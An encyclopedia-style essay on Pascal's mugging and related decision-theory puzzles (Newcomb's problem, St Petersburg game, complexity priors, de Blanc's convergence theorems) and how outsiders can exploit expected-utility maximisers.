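# Pascal's mugging and the manipulation of decision rules by outsiders

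## Expected utility and the ways an outsider can exploit it

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose when it does not know the outcomes of its choices. A stranger asks for a small sum and promises an enormous reward. The promise is almost certainly worthless, but the reward is so large that, by the most widely accepted rule for weighing risks, paying looks better than refusing. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named the problem in a 2007 blog post. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) gave the problem its best-known form, a short dialogue between a mugger and a fictional Blaise Pascal.

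Pascal's mugging belongs to a larger family of cases in which an outsider, the manipulator, knows something about how the victim decides and shapes an offer, a threat or a message around that knowledge. Some of these cases involve no astronomical rewards. In one, a man threatens to injure himself, and in another, a homeowner gets a letter about termites. The victims lose their money because they correctly follow a respectable rule, which is nearly always some version of maximising expected utility.

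### Credence, utility and an umbrella

A credence is the probability an agent gives to a claim, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). A utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU(A) = Σ P(o if A) · U(o)

Here A is the act, o runs through the possible outcomes, U(o) is the utility of an outcome, and P(o if A) is the probability of that outcome if the agent does A. The rule is to choose the act with the highest total.

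In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, Briggs gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella is a nuisance but keeps the walker dry, for a utility of 5 whether or not it rains. Leaving it at home has a utility of 10 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains. The expected utility of taking it is therefore 5, and that of leaving it is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

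The advice depends on the sizes of the utilities as well as their order. If the walker ranks the outcomes as before but assigns 4 to staying dry with the umbrella, 8 to staying dry without it and 2 to getting wet, taking the umbrella scores 4 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should now leave it. Because the rule multiplies utility by probability, a large utility can make up for a small probability. An outcome with a hundredth of the probability carries the same weight if it is a hundred times as good, and Pascal's mugger exploits this by promising an enormous payoff.

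Utility is distinct from money because each further coin is worth less to a person the more he already has. Daniel Bernoulli pointed this out in 1738, noting that a rich man might sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000 while a pauper should not. Classical utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham took utility to be pleasure or happiness. Most decision theorists today take it to be a measure of an agent's preferences, which can be for anything, including the good of strangers. The calculations below follow the usual practice of using money as a stand-in for utility.

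Briggs describes two sorts of defence for the view that people should maximise expected utility, even though they often don't. One is that doing so gives better results in the long run. This defence looks weakest in cases like the mugger's, because nobody lives through enough trials for a chance of one in several quadrillion to average out. The other rests on representation theorems, the best known of which is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's, from 1944. They proved that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet a few conditions (for instance, that whoever prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z) chooses as if maximising expected utility on some assignment of numbers to outcomes.

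### Utility with and without a ceiling

A utility function is bounded if every outcome's utility lies between two fixed numbers. It is unbounded if utilities can be arbitrarily high or arbitrarily low.

A utility function can be unbounded even if every outcome has a finite value, in which case no outcome is best. In Pascal's Wager, the seventeenth-century argument from which the mugging takes its name, eternal life with God has infinite value, so any credence above zero is enough to make belief the better bet. Bostrom's mugger, by contrast, assures Pascal that his powers are "strictly finite".

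The standard illustration of this problem is the St Petersburg game, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022). Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that happens on toss n, the player receives 2ⁿ dollars: $2 with probability 1/2, $4 with probability 1/4, $8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each of the infinitely many possible outcomes adds one dollar to the expected payout, so the expected payout is infinite, though every actual payout is finite. Bernoulli's point that each extra dollar is worth less to someone who has more money can make the expected utility of this version finite. It does not help if the prizes are in units of utility, which already account for the shrinking value of money.

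A ceiling does help. If no outcome can be worth more than 1,000,000 units, the first nineteen possible prizes still contribute one unit each. The later prizes have a combined probability of about 1 in 524,000 and are each worth at most 1,000,000, so together they add just under 2, and the game is worth about 21. Vann McGee argued in 1999 that utility functions ought to be bounded, which would resolve paradoxes of this kind.

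An upper bound on an agent's utility limits how much a manipulator can influence it with improbable promises. If the agent's utility cannot exceed 1,000,000, a promise it believes with a credence of one in a billion can add at most 0.001 to the expected utility of paying. Without an upper bound, some promise is always large enough to persuade the agent to pay, provided its credence stays the same as the promise grows.

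Some exploits work even when utilities are bounded. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, assume bounds that keep all the sums finite, but the agents they describe still lose money to people who can predict them. This weakness comes from a different part of the expected utility formula.

### Evidence and causes

The "if" in the expected utility formula is easy to misread. Weirich's *Causal Decision Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, begins with a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, so he had better not study. He mistakenly treats the result as settled regardless of what he does. Studying makes passing more likely, and the probabilities in the sum have to reflect that.

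An act can make an outcome more likely by helping to cause it or merely by being evidence for it. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, for example, that is evidence that the next toss will also land heads, but the first result doesn't cause the second. Decision theorists disagree over whether an agent should count this kind of non-causal evidence when the first event is the agent's own act.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) counts it. The agent uses the ordinary conditional probability of each outcome given the act:

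EU(A) = Σ P(o | A) · U(o), where P(o | A) = P(o and A) / P(A)

In effect the EDT agent chooses the act that would be the best news to learn it had chosen.

Causal decision theory (CDT) leaves it out. The agent uses the probability of each outcome under the act's causal influence:

EU(A) = Σ P(o | do(A)) · U(o)

The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. To work out the sum, the agent imagines intervening to set its act to A. It then adjusts the probabilities of everything the act would cause and leaves all other probabilities unchanged. Robert Stalnaker, David Lewis and others built versions with different formal methods, but all of them share the idea that an agent should hold fixed whatever it cannot affect.

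The two formulas agree about the umbrella, since carrying one neither causes rain nor is a sign of it. They give different answers when an act is a sign of something it does not cause. The standard example is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

An agent faces two boxes. The clear one contains $1,000, and the opaque one contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast the agent's choice and gone away. She put the million in the opaque box if she expected one-boxing and left it empty if she expected two-boxing. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, her forecasts are right 99% of the time.

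| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An EDT agent treats one-boxing as strong evidence that the opaque box is full and two-boxing as strong evidence that it is empty. The expected value of one-boxing is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and that of two-boxing is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so the agent takes one box.

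A CDT agent reasons that nothing it does now can change what is in the box. If its credence that the box is full is p, one-boxing has an expected value of $1,000,000 × p, and two-boxing has an expected value exactly $1,000 higher, whatever p is. The agent therefore takes both boxes. Because the predictor foresaw this and left the box empty, the agent usually leaves with $1,000.

With these prizes, the EDT agent one-boxes as soon as the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05%, barely better than a coin toss. *An Opinionated Introduction to Newcombology* makes the same point about a game with the same payoffs between two people who think alike, and concludes that weak versions of Newcomb's problem are common in ordinary life because people are slightly informative about one another.

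Philosophers have argued about the right answer for more than fifty years. Schwarz, in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, argues for two-boxing by imagining a friend who can see inside the opaque box. She will advise taking both boxes whatever she sees, and it seems odd to defy advice one knows in advance to be correct. One-boxers answer that they are the ones who get the million. Two-boxers reply that people who fly business class are also richer than people who fly economy, but flying business class doesn't make them rich. Likewise, one-boxers end up richer only because the boxes they faced held more money. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this reply because the predictor rewards a choice that any agent is free to make. They defend a third theory, functional decision theory, under which an agent also one-boxes.

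Newcomb's predictor gives money away, but in an exercise for students, Schwarz makes her an extortionist. Before the agent chooses, the predictor threatens to reveal what is in the opaque box unless she gets £100,000, and an EDT agent pays.

The predictor threatens only to reveal truthfully what is in the opaque box. Once the agent can see the contents, its choice is no longer evidence about them, so it will take both boxes whatever it sees. But a predictor whose forecasts are 95% reliable, as Schwarz assumes, will probably have foreseen this and left the box empty. Refusing to pay is therefore evidence that the box is empty, and has an expected value of about £51,000. Paying keeps the box shut and lets the agent one-box, which is worth £950,000, or £850,000 after the fee. A CDT agent would pay nothing, because it would have taken both boxes anyway.

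### What a manipulator can use

An outsider can exploit an agent by using the probabilities it states, the decision rule it is known to follow, or a prediction of its choice.

When the mugger in Bostrom's dialogue asks how likely he is to keep his promise, Pascal answers "one in 10 quadrillion", and the mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days for the wallet. The mugger can exploit the stated probability because he sets the size of the reward after hearing it. An agent who answers honestly in effect tells the manipulator how large a reward to promise.

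An outsider who knows someone's moral or decision rule can exploit it without relying on long odds. In *Bentham's Mugging* (Gustafsson 2022), a mugger notices a utilitarian pin on Bentham's lapel and announces that he will cut off his own finger unless Bentham gives him ten pounds. Bentham believes he ought to do whatever produces the most utility for everyone, and a stranger's finger is worth more than ten pounds. The threat works because Bentham can be quite sure the mugger means it, whereas Pascal's mugger needs almost no credibility.

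A manipulator who can predict an agent's choice can act before the agent does. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a predictor who sends a homeowner a demand for $1,000 only if she either has no termites and will pay, or has termites and will refuse. An EDT agent pays, although the money has no effect on the termites. The predictor makes no promises and doesn't need to lie.

Real cases combine these materials. Bostrom's mugger has also heard that Pascal maximises expected utility, and a predictor will usually forecast a choice by working out what the agent's rule implies. A defence against one form of exploitation may therefore fail against another. Keeping one's credences secret does not protect against somebody who can forecast one's choice, and a ceiling on utility does not help Bentham, because only one finger is at stake.

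A manipulator designs a situation around someone's decision rule, and can do it again as long as the rule stays the same. Gustafsson's mugger does come back, but by then Bentham has stopped wearing the pin in public because it had become too expensive. This possibility of repetition distinguishes exploitation from bad luck. A walker who leaves her umbrella at home when the chance of rain is 10%, and gets soaked, has chosen well and been unlucky. No one arranged the rain around her decision rule, and getting wet does not make her more likely to be rained on again.

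For the same reason, the rarity of such situations is little comfort. A defender of causal decision theory (CDT) can say that getting Newcomb's problem wrong hardly matters because the problem almost never comes up. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) reply in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* that if a causal decision theorist will voluntarily lose money to someone in a problem of this kind, that person has a strong incentive to create one. Past frequency is then a poor guide to how often such problems will arise once people know they can profit from them.

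Still, losing to someone who designed the situation does not by itself show that a decision rule is bad, because someone with enough money can penalise any rule. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an agent who always picks the option that comes first in the alphabet. This agent would do very well if a predictor rewarded exactly that habit and punished everyone else, but that would be no reason to adopt the habit. They call a problem fair if it rewards or punishes agents for what they predictably choose, and unfair if it does so for their decision procedure as such. Many causal decision theorists would not accept this distinction, since they think Newcomb's predictor rewards an irrational choice.

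Design and repetition are not enough for exploitation either, because honest trade has both. A man who sells umbrellas outside a station has built his business around what commuters want, and he is there every wet day, but his customers benefit because they go home dry. Exploitation also requires that the agent end up worse off, which is clearer in some cases than in others. The homeowner who always pays has termites exactly as often as one who throws the letters away, and she has less money. It is harder to say whether Pascal is worse off, because by his own figures he has given up one happy day for an expected hundred.

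## The mugger's argument, premise by premise

In Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal reaches those figures in stages, turning down three offers before he accepts one. He refuses the early offers for a good reason, and the mugger wins by getting him to disregard it.

### The offers Pascal refuses

The mugger tries to rob Pascal but has forgotten his gun, so he proposes a deal instead. If Pascal hands over his wallet now, the mugger will come to his house tomorrow with double its value. Pascal refuses, and refuses again when the mugger offers ten times its value. The mugger asks how likely he is to keep his promise, and Pascal guesses 1 in 1,000.

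The wallet holds 10 livres. If Pascal's credence that the mugger will pay is 1 in 1,000, a promise of 100 livres has an expected value of a tenth of a livre, so Pascal was right to refuse. The mugger therefore raises his offer to 20,000 livres. If Pascal's credence stayed at 1 in 1,000, the new promise would be worth 20 livres, twice what the wallet holds.

But Pascal explains that his credence of 1 in 1,000 was for the 100 livres. He thinks the mugger is much less likely to deliver 20,000, and doubts that the mugger even has that much money. Any credence below 1 in 2,000 makes refusing the better bet. Up to this point, maximising expected utility has served Pascal well, because he gives less credence to larger promises, which are harder to keep.

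### The question that covers every promise

The mugger now changes his approach. He has recognised Pascal and heard that Pascal maximises expected utility, measured by adding up happy days of life. Pascal confirms this and adds that his utility function is unbounded and that 2,000 happy days are twice as good as 1,000. He rejects risk aversion (preferring a safer prospect to a riskier one with the same average value) and temporal discounting (giving a benefit less weight because it comes later).

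The mugger remarks that he could probably manage without those last two admissions, though they make things easier. He is mostly right. If each extra happy day added a little less than the one before, so that utility grew only with the square root of the number of days, utility would still have no ceiling, and a mugger who needed to offer 10¹⁸ units could promise 10³⁶ days. Discounting would give him more trouble. If Pascal gave each year's happiness 99% of the weight of the year before, an endless run of happy days would be worth only about 36,500 of today's, and the mugger would have to promise better days instead of more of them.

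The mugger next claims to be an Operator of the Seventh Dimension, with magical powers that let him give Pascal any finite amount of money or utility. This addresses Pascal's earlier objection, because a man with such powers would not run out of livres, so it is less obvious that he would find a large promise harder to keep than a small one. Pascal's credence that the mugger has these powers is one in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵).

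The mugger then asks how probable it is that he has the powers and will use them to keep any promise he makes that night, "however extravagantly generous it may seem". Pascal thinks that a real Operator might well be telling the truth about this too, and answers one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). This implies a one-in-ten chance that a genuine Operator would keep his word.

The mugger asked nearly the same question earlier, and it failed. Pascal's answer then was about a particular sum, so he could revise it when the sum changed, but his new answer covers every sum in advance. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan 2023) rewrites the scene with a Pascal who won't quote odds until he has heard the reward, an option Bostrom's Pascal doesn't consider.

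### The sum

The mugger values the contents of the wallet at one happy day, which he calls 1 util. At a credence of 10⁻¹⁶, a promise of 10¹⁶ happy days has an expected value of exactly 1 util, so the trade would break even. He then says he feels generous and promises 1,000 quadrillion days (10¹⁸) instead:

Expected gain = (10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸) − 1 = 100 − 1 = 99 utils

The mugger offers Pascal about 2.7 quadrillion years of happiness, some 200,000 times the age of the universe, in return for 10 livres. Pascal admits that he can see no flaw in the mathematics, which is correct.

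Pascal would have done no better by being more suspicious, because whatever nonzero credence p he states, the mugger can offer him an expected gain of 99 utils by promising 100/p days.

| Credence Pascal states | Happy days promised | Expected gain, less the wallet |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 10¹⁸ | 99 utils |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 10³² | 99 utils |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 10¹⁰² | 99 utils |

The mugger can also demand more. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, an online essay, points out that he could ask his victim to spread a new cult or help bomb buildings. Suppose Pascal expects 10,000 more happy days and the mugger demands all of them. At Pascal's stated credence, a promise of 10²¹ days has an expected value of 100,000 utils, so Pascal should agree by his own rule.

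### Five premises

Without the alley and the magic, the argument runs as follows.

1. Pascal ought to choose the act with the highest expected utility.
2. His utility function is unbounded.
3. His credence that the mugger will deliver is above zero.
4. That credence does not fall as fast as the promise grows, so the credence multiplied by the promised utility eventually exceeds any fixed price.
5. Nothing on the other side offsets the promise. Refusing carries no comparable chance of a comparable reward, and paying carries no comparable chance of a comparable disaster.

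Therefore, there is some promise for which Pascal ought to hand over his wallet.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who thinks Pascal should keep his money has to reject at least one of them. Pascal openly accepts the first two, and he concedes the third when he names a figure. He never asserts the fourth, which the mugger introduces through the wording of his question, and neither man mentions the fifth.

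People who reject premise 1 change the rule for choosing. The best-known change is probability discounting, which means treating probabilities below some threshold as zero when deciding. If Pascal ignored every chance smaller than one in a trillion, he would ignore this mugger's offer, however large the promised reward. Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism* lists several alternatives, including a rule based on stochastic dominance, which Tarsney (2018) defends in *Exceeding Expectations*. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. Taken on its own, the mugger's offer leaves Pascal free to refuse under this rule, because neither option dominates. Paying gives him a better chance of an astronomical reward, but refusing gives him a far better chance of ending the night no poorer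 than he began it.

Rejecting premise 2 means putting a ceiling on utility, which also limits what an improbable promise can be worth.

Pascal could reject premise 3 simply by saying that the chance is zero, but then he could never learn otherwise. Updating on evidence multiplies a starting credence by a factor that depends on how well the evidence fits, and zero multiplied by anything is zero. If the mugger came back the next morning and delivered the first thousand years of bliss, Pascal would still have to be certain that no more was coming. Hiller and Hasan's Pascal tries an infinitesimal credence, which is greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. This also blocks the mugger's calculation, because an infinitesimal multiplied by a finite promise never amounts to a whole util. But it has much the same drawback, since multiplying an infinitesimal credence by any ordinary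 factor leaves it infinitesimal.

Premise 4 is about how fast Pascal's credence falls as the promise grows. Suppose his credence in a promise of one happy day is 10⁻¹⁶, and each hundredfold increase in the promise cuts that credence to a tenth. The expected value still rises, and it matches the value of the wallet at 10³² days. If each tenfold increase cuts his credence to a tenth instead, the promise is worth 10⁻¹⁶ utils however large it gets, so the mugger can't make it large enough to justify handing over the wallet.

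Pascal therefore needs a credence that falls at least as fast as the promise grows. In Hiller and Hasan's dialogue, he offers a formula that does this and caps the value of any number of happy days at a millionth of a util. When the mugger introduces a boss who can multiply the rewards, Pascal switches to a steeper formula, and the mugger objects that the change is ad hoc. The objection is fair, because Pascal admits that he has no clear idea what the formula should be, apart from wanting to avoid the mugger's conclusion. To reject premise 4 honestly, he needs an independent reason to think that credence falls that quickly.

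Hiller and Hasan's own solution is to reject premise 5. They have a stranger ask what might happen if Pascal declines. Perhaps somebody else in the alley will give him 1,000 quadrillion happy days because he declined. This possibility is as outlandish as the mugger's story, but Hiller and Hasan argue that Pascal has no reason to expect more from one set of outlandish possibilities than from the other. If his credence in the reward for refusing is also 10⁻¹⁶, the two possible rewards cancel, and he only has to compare keeping his wallet with losing it.

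However, the expected rewards for paying and refusing have to match very closely. If Pascal's credence in the reward for refusing is 0.98 × 10⁻¹⁶, paying is still better by 1 util after subtracting the cost of the wallet. If both rewards are 10²⁰ days, the two credences have to agree to within one part in 10,000. Hiller and Hasan can reply that Pascal has no grounds for even a small difference, but the mugger is standing in front of him and has at least promised to reward him for paying.

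### Why the mugger keeps his powers finite

Just before he gives in, Pascal says he has been having doubts about infinite values, and that some criticisms of Pascal's Wager have made him wonder whether he is confused about them. The mugger truthfully replies that the offer involves no infinities.

The Wager depends on the infinite value of heaven, which gives betting on God infinite expected utility at any positive credence. One standard criticism is that too many other options also have infinite expected utility. Somebody who tosses a coin to decide whether to bet on God has half the chance of heaven, but half of infinity is still infinity. Tarsney, crediting Alan Hájek, notes that the expected value rule treats two options with some chance of an infinite reward as equally good, even if one makes that reward much more likely.

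A defender of the Wager cannot easily reply that heaven is merely better than anyone can imagine. In *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, Hájek reads Pascal as holding that nothing could be better than salvation. He cites Pascal's remark that adding one to infinity makes no difference to it.

The coin toss causes no difficulty in the mugging case, because the utilities are finite and can be compared in the ordinary way. If Pascal tosses a coin to decide whether to hand over his wallet, his expected gain is 49.5 utils. If he hands it over outright, his expected gain is 99, so that option ranks higher.

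Another criticism of the Wager, the many-gods objection, is that some other deity might offer an infinite reward for a different belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* point out that the reward could also come from something other than a god, such as a machine that produced infinite pleasure. Or it could come from a perverse deity who punished people for betting on him and rewarded those who did not. Once every option has some chance of an infinite reward, they all have the same infinite expected utility, no matter how much the probabilities differ.

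This makes the mugger's argument harder to answer than the Wager in one respect. In the Wager, a rival reward with a thousandth of the probability is enough for a tie, but in the mugging, a rival reward as large as the mugger's with a thousandth of the probability lowers the expected gain of a hundred utils by only a tenth of a util. Hiller and Hasan's reply resembles the many-gods objection, but it needs the two sides to be nearly equal, which the original objection does not require.

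The finite payoff is also why the mugger has to ask his question, since a finite promise may be too small to persuade a sceptical listener. A preacher who uses the Wager need not know how sceptical his listener is, because the payoff he promises is infinite.

The argument still involves infinity. When Hiller and Hasan's Pascal asks for the largest reward the mugger can deliver, the mugger replies that each reward is finite but there is no limit to how large it can be. The mugger therefore needs a victim whose utility function is unbounded.

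### The strict and loose senses of the term

None of the five premises requires an actual mugger, and many writers use the term "Pascal's mugging" for cases that have no mugger. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026), for example, applies it to the threat that many very improbable hypotheses, each with enormous stakes, pose to rational decisions. This extension is reasonable because a hypothesis in a journal can dominate an expected utility calculation just as a stranger's promise can, even though no one designed the hypothesis to take the reader's money.

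People also use "Pascal's mugging" loosely for almost any appeal to high stakes, whether or not the probability is small. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky (2013) complains that the phrase has come to mean the feeling of being mugged that some people get from high-stakes charitable appeals, and says this is enough to make him regret inventing it.

*The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* (2009) describes the underlying mistake using the example of cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. A supporter says that success could bring a thousand extra years of life, and a critic replies that this is just Pascal's Wager. The critic notices that the payoff is large enough to support the argument even if the probability were tiny, and concludes that the probability is tiny. But the size of a payoff doesn't by itself show that it is improbable.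 Cryonics may be a poor bet, but the critic has to argue that it is unlikely to work.

The comparison is fair only if the probability is small enough. In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager Is Even Worse* (2013), Yudkowsky retells an exchange between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi from the early days of nuclear research. Fermi called a chain reaction in uranium a "remote possibility", which he told Rabi meant ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent is not remote if it means we may die of it. Yudkowsky thinks even ten per cent was too low, given what physicists then knew.

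*Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* puts the line much lower, noting that people routinely insure against one-in-a-million risks or take steps to prevent them. Pascal's credence in the mugger is ten billion times smaller than one in a million. Yudkowsky is less tolerant of long odds. In the same post as the Fermi story, he warns against building a life around odds of 1 in 10,000, however large the reward, because he thinks such plans almost always fail. So even people who object to the loose use do not agree on a boundary.

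Some cases fall between the two senses. Balfour (2021), in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, imagines a mugger in a pub who asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. The brewery also develops vaccines, he says, and needs another £2 for its electricity bill if it is to stop a plague that would wipe out humanity. Pascal gives the plague a credence of one in a billion, and the story about the brewery one in a million if the plague is real, which makes one in a quadrillion for both. If humanity survives, about 10¹⁶ people could live in the future, so the pint saves an expected ten lives. Pascal objects that humanity will probably die out early anyway, and cuts the figure to a tenth of a life. At 20,000 days to a life, that is still 2,000 days for £2. (Balfour's mugger says 200, which undersells his own case.)

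The victim's credence is as tiny as in Bostrom's version, and his commitments are the same. But Balfour's mugger takes his stakes from published estimates of how long humanity might last, so he can't raise them at will. Had Pascal put his credence at 10⁻²⁵, the pint would have yielded an expected two seconds of life, even before he allowed for early extinction. Bostrom's mugger would have responded to such a low credence by promising a larger reward.

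Yudkowsky thinks that a promise that can keep growing in this way is essential to the problem, and that Bostrom's 10¹⁸ days are far too few to show it. In *Pascal's Muggle* he says he would be willing to give a random stranger less than one chance in 10¹⁸ of having such powers. Bostrom's mugger could reply by promising more, since he always waits to hear the credence first. But this reply assumes that the credence stays the same as the promise grows, which is premise 4. Bostrom's mugger gets that premise by asking a cleverly worded question. Yudkowsky argues for it in his original version, on the grounds that a short description can pick out a number so large that, on a standard way of setting starting probabilities, the credence cannot shrink as fast as the promise grows.

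## Making the probability shrink as the promise grows

In Yudkowsky's 2007 post, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from "outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people if he doesn't get it. Bostrom's mugger makes an offer instead of a threat, but the calculation has the same form, because paying Yudkowsky's stranger gives some tiny chance of saving that many lives. Yudkowsky picked the number because it is unimaginably large but takes only six characters to write.

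### Large numbers with short descriptions

The notation comes from the computer scientist Donald Knuth. One arrow means ordinary exponentiation, so 3^3 = 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. Two arrows mean repeated exponentiation:

3^^3 = 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987

Three arrows repeat the two-arrow operation. 3^^^3 is 3^^(3^^3), a tower of exponents with 7,625,597,484,987 threes in it. A tower of just five threes already has more digits than the observable universe has atoms. In the sequence that starts 3, 3^^3, 3^^^3, each number is the height of the tower of threes that makes the next. The four-arrow number 3^^^^3 is the term in position 3^^^3 of that sequence.

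A sensible way of assigning credences might make a threat of this size improbable enough to ignore. The usual candidate is a complexity prior, a starting probability that halves with each extra bit needed to specify a hypothesis. Twenty extra bits therefore make a hypothesis about a million times less probable. This formalizes Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler explanations. The best-known version, Solomonoff induction, measures the complexity of a hypothesis by the length of the shortest computer program that generates its predictions.

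The mugger's story is also more complex than it sounds. "Magic powers" is two words of English, but a program would have to specify the laws of the outer universe, the mugger's mind and his channel of communication with whoever runs the simulation. Suppose this takes 1,000 bits, which gives the story a credence of about 10⁻³⁰¹. If he threatened a googol people (10¹⁰⁰), the expected number of lives at stake would be about 10⁻²⁰¹, which is too small to justify paying him.

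But a complexity prior counts the length of a program and ignores how long the program takes to run. A program that computes 3^^^^3 is only a few lines long, although no computer in our universe could finish running it. If those lines add 500 bits, the credence drops to roughly 10⁻⁴⁵². Multiplying 3^^^^3 by 10⁻⁴⁵² barely changes it. Yudkowsky says the same would be true of a probability with enough zeros after the decimal point to fill a book as long as the Bible.

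Most large numbers would not help the mugger. A random million-digit number usually has no description much shorter than the number itself, which takes about 3.3 million bits, so a complexity prior lowers the credence by about as much as the number raises the stakes. The mugger succeeds by choosing one of the rare large numbers with short descriptions. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky says that this takes at least two exponentiations, as in a googolplex, which is 10 to the power of a googol. For the prior to offset a googolplex lives, the mugger's story would have to be more than a googol bits long.

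This is his argument for premise 4, that credence does not fall as fast as the promise grows.

Yudkowsky worried about how this would affect an artificial intelligence. A person laughs at the mugger and assumes he is a philosopher trying to make some quick money. He asked what would happen if someone built an AI that used a workable approximation of Solomonoff induction and somebody tried the mugging on it as a joke. The AI would act on the result of its calculation. Unless the astronomical possibilities on either side cancelled exactly, the tiny difference between them would determine everything it did, and it would give almost no weight to the fate of the Earth.

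He also takes his own reluctance to pay as evidence that he does not reason by Solomonoff induction, and he tries to work out what he does instead. Perhaps he has an instinct against arguments that anyone could make, or he ignores very small probabilities.

One repair Yudkowsky considers is to penalise hypotheses for the time and memory their programs need. This would stop the mugger, since simulating 3^^^^3 people takes an enormous amount of computation. But it would also favour any universe that takes less computation, so an agent with this prior ought to believe in "tiny lights on a painted backdrop" rather than real galaxies. He calls the repair a hack and doubts that explanations requiring more computation are less likely.

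### Sums that never settle

The problem arises even without a mugger, because an agent that maximises expected utility has to add up the consequences of each act under every hypothesis it considers possible, including the hypothesis that scratching its nose will save 3^^^^3 people.

Yudkowsky explains that complexity priors work well for prediction because every hypothesis gives an event a probability between 0 and 1. A forecast of rain is a weighted average of these probabilities, and the more complex hypotheses have too little weight to change it much. But if utilities are unbounded and grow faster than the weights shrink, each new batch of hypotheses can contribute more to expected utility than all the earlier ones, and the sum never converges.

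The St Petersburg game, in which every possible prize adds the same amount to the expected value, is the simplest example of such a sum. It makes choosing difficult in the same way as the infinite value of heaven in Pascal's Wager. Ord points out in *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) that a half chance of playing the game has the same expected value as playing it for certain, and so does a version with every prize doubled.

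In the St Petersburg game someone designed the prizes to produce this result. Peter de Blanc, one of the people with whom Yudkowsky had discussed the problem in 2006, proved that a complexity prior produces something like it for every new act. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, treats the world as an unknown function. The agent puts in a whole number, which stands for an act, and gets another back, which stands for the outcome. It has tried finitely many inputs so far. The theorem makes three assumptions:

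1. The agent's hypotheses include every computable function that fits what it has seen. A function is computable if some program can work out its value for every input.
2. Each of these hypotheses has a positive probability, and a computable rule can give a positive floor below which that probability does not fall. Ordinary complexity priors meet this condition.
3. The agent's utility function is unbounded, and the absolute size of its utilities is always at least that of some unbounded computable function.

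It follows that the expected utility of any untried act is a sum that does not converge.

The proof uses a numbered list of all programs and a function B, where B(x) is the largest number that any of the first x programs returns for the act in question. B resembles the Busy Beaver function, which outgrows every function a computer can calculate. For any computable function, B is larger at infinitely many values of x.

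For each program that returns a number, de Blanc constructs a hypothesis that agrees with everything the agent has observed but predicts that untried acts lead to an outcome whose utility is at least that number in absolute value. By the second assumption, the probabilities of these hypotheses have a computable lower bound, so their reciprocals have a computable upper bound. B exceeds that upper bound infinitely often, so for infinitely many hypotheses the probability multiplied by the utility is at least 1 or at most −1. A sum with infinitely many such terms cannot converge.

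Bounded utilities always give convergent sums, so de Blanc concludes that a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded. For an agent with this sort of prior, premise 2 of the mugger's argument is therefore enough to stop expected utilities from converging.

De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly and has to compare whole policies. If its utilities have no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If they have no lower limit either, it is always undefined. This holds for both paying and refusing, so the mugger cannot argue that paying has the higher expected utility. But this is a worse problem than losing five dollars, because the agent cannot rank any other pair of policies by expected utility either.

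De Blanc thinks a bounded utility function may be the simplest solution. Other options are to consider fewer hypotheses or to use an uncomputable utility function. For example, an agent could value its perceptions according to the length of the shortest program that generates them, so that no simple description can yield a large payoff. The theorem also assumes that utility depends only on what the agent perceives. De Blanc calls this perhaps his most questionable assumption, because it is like supposing that people care about their perceptions of their families rather than about their families. Without this assumption, the theorem no longer applies, but the agent's expected utility sums may still not converge.

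Even an agent whose expected utilities are all well defined may have no best policy. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives an example involving AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with a complexity prior. The agent should take a certain action eventually, but it always does better by waiting one more step. To rule out such cases, the paper requires the utility function to be continuous, which roughly means that events in the very distant future make little difference to total utility.

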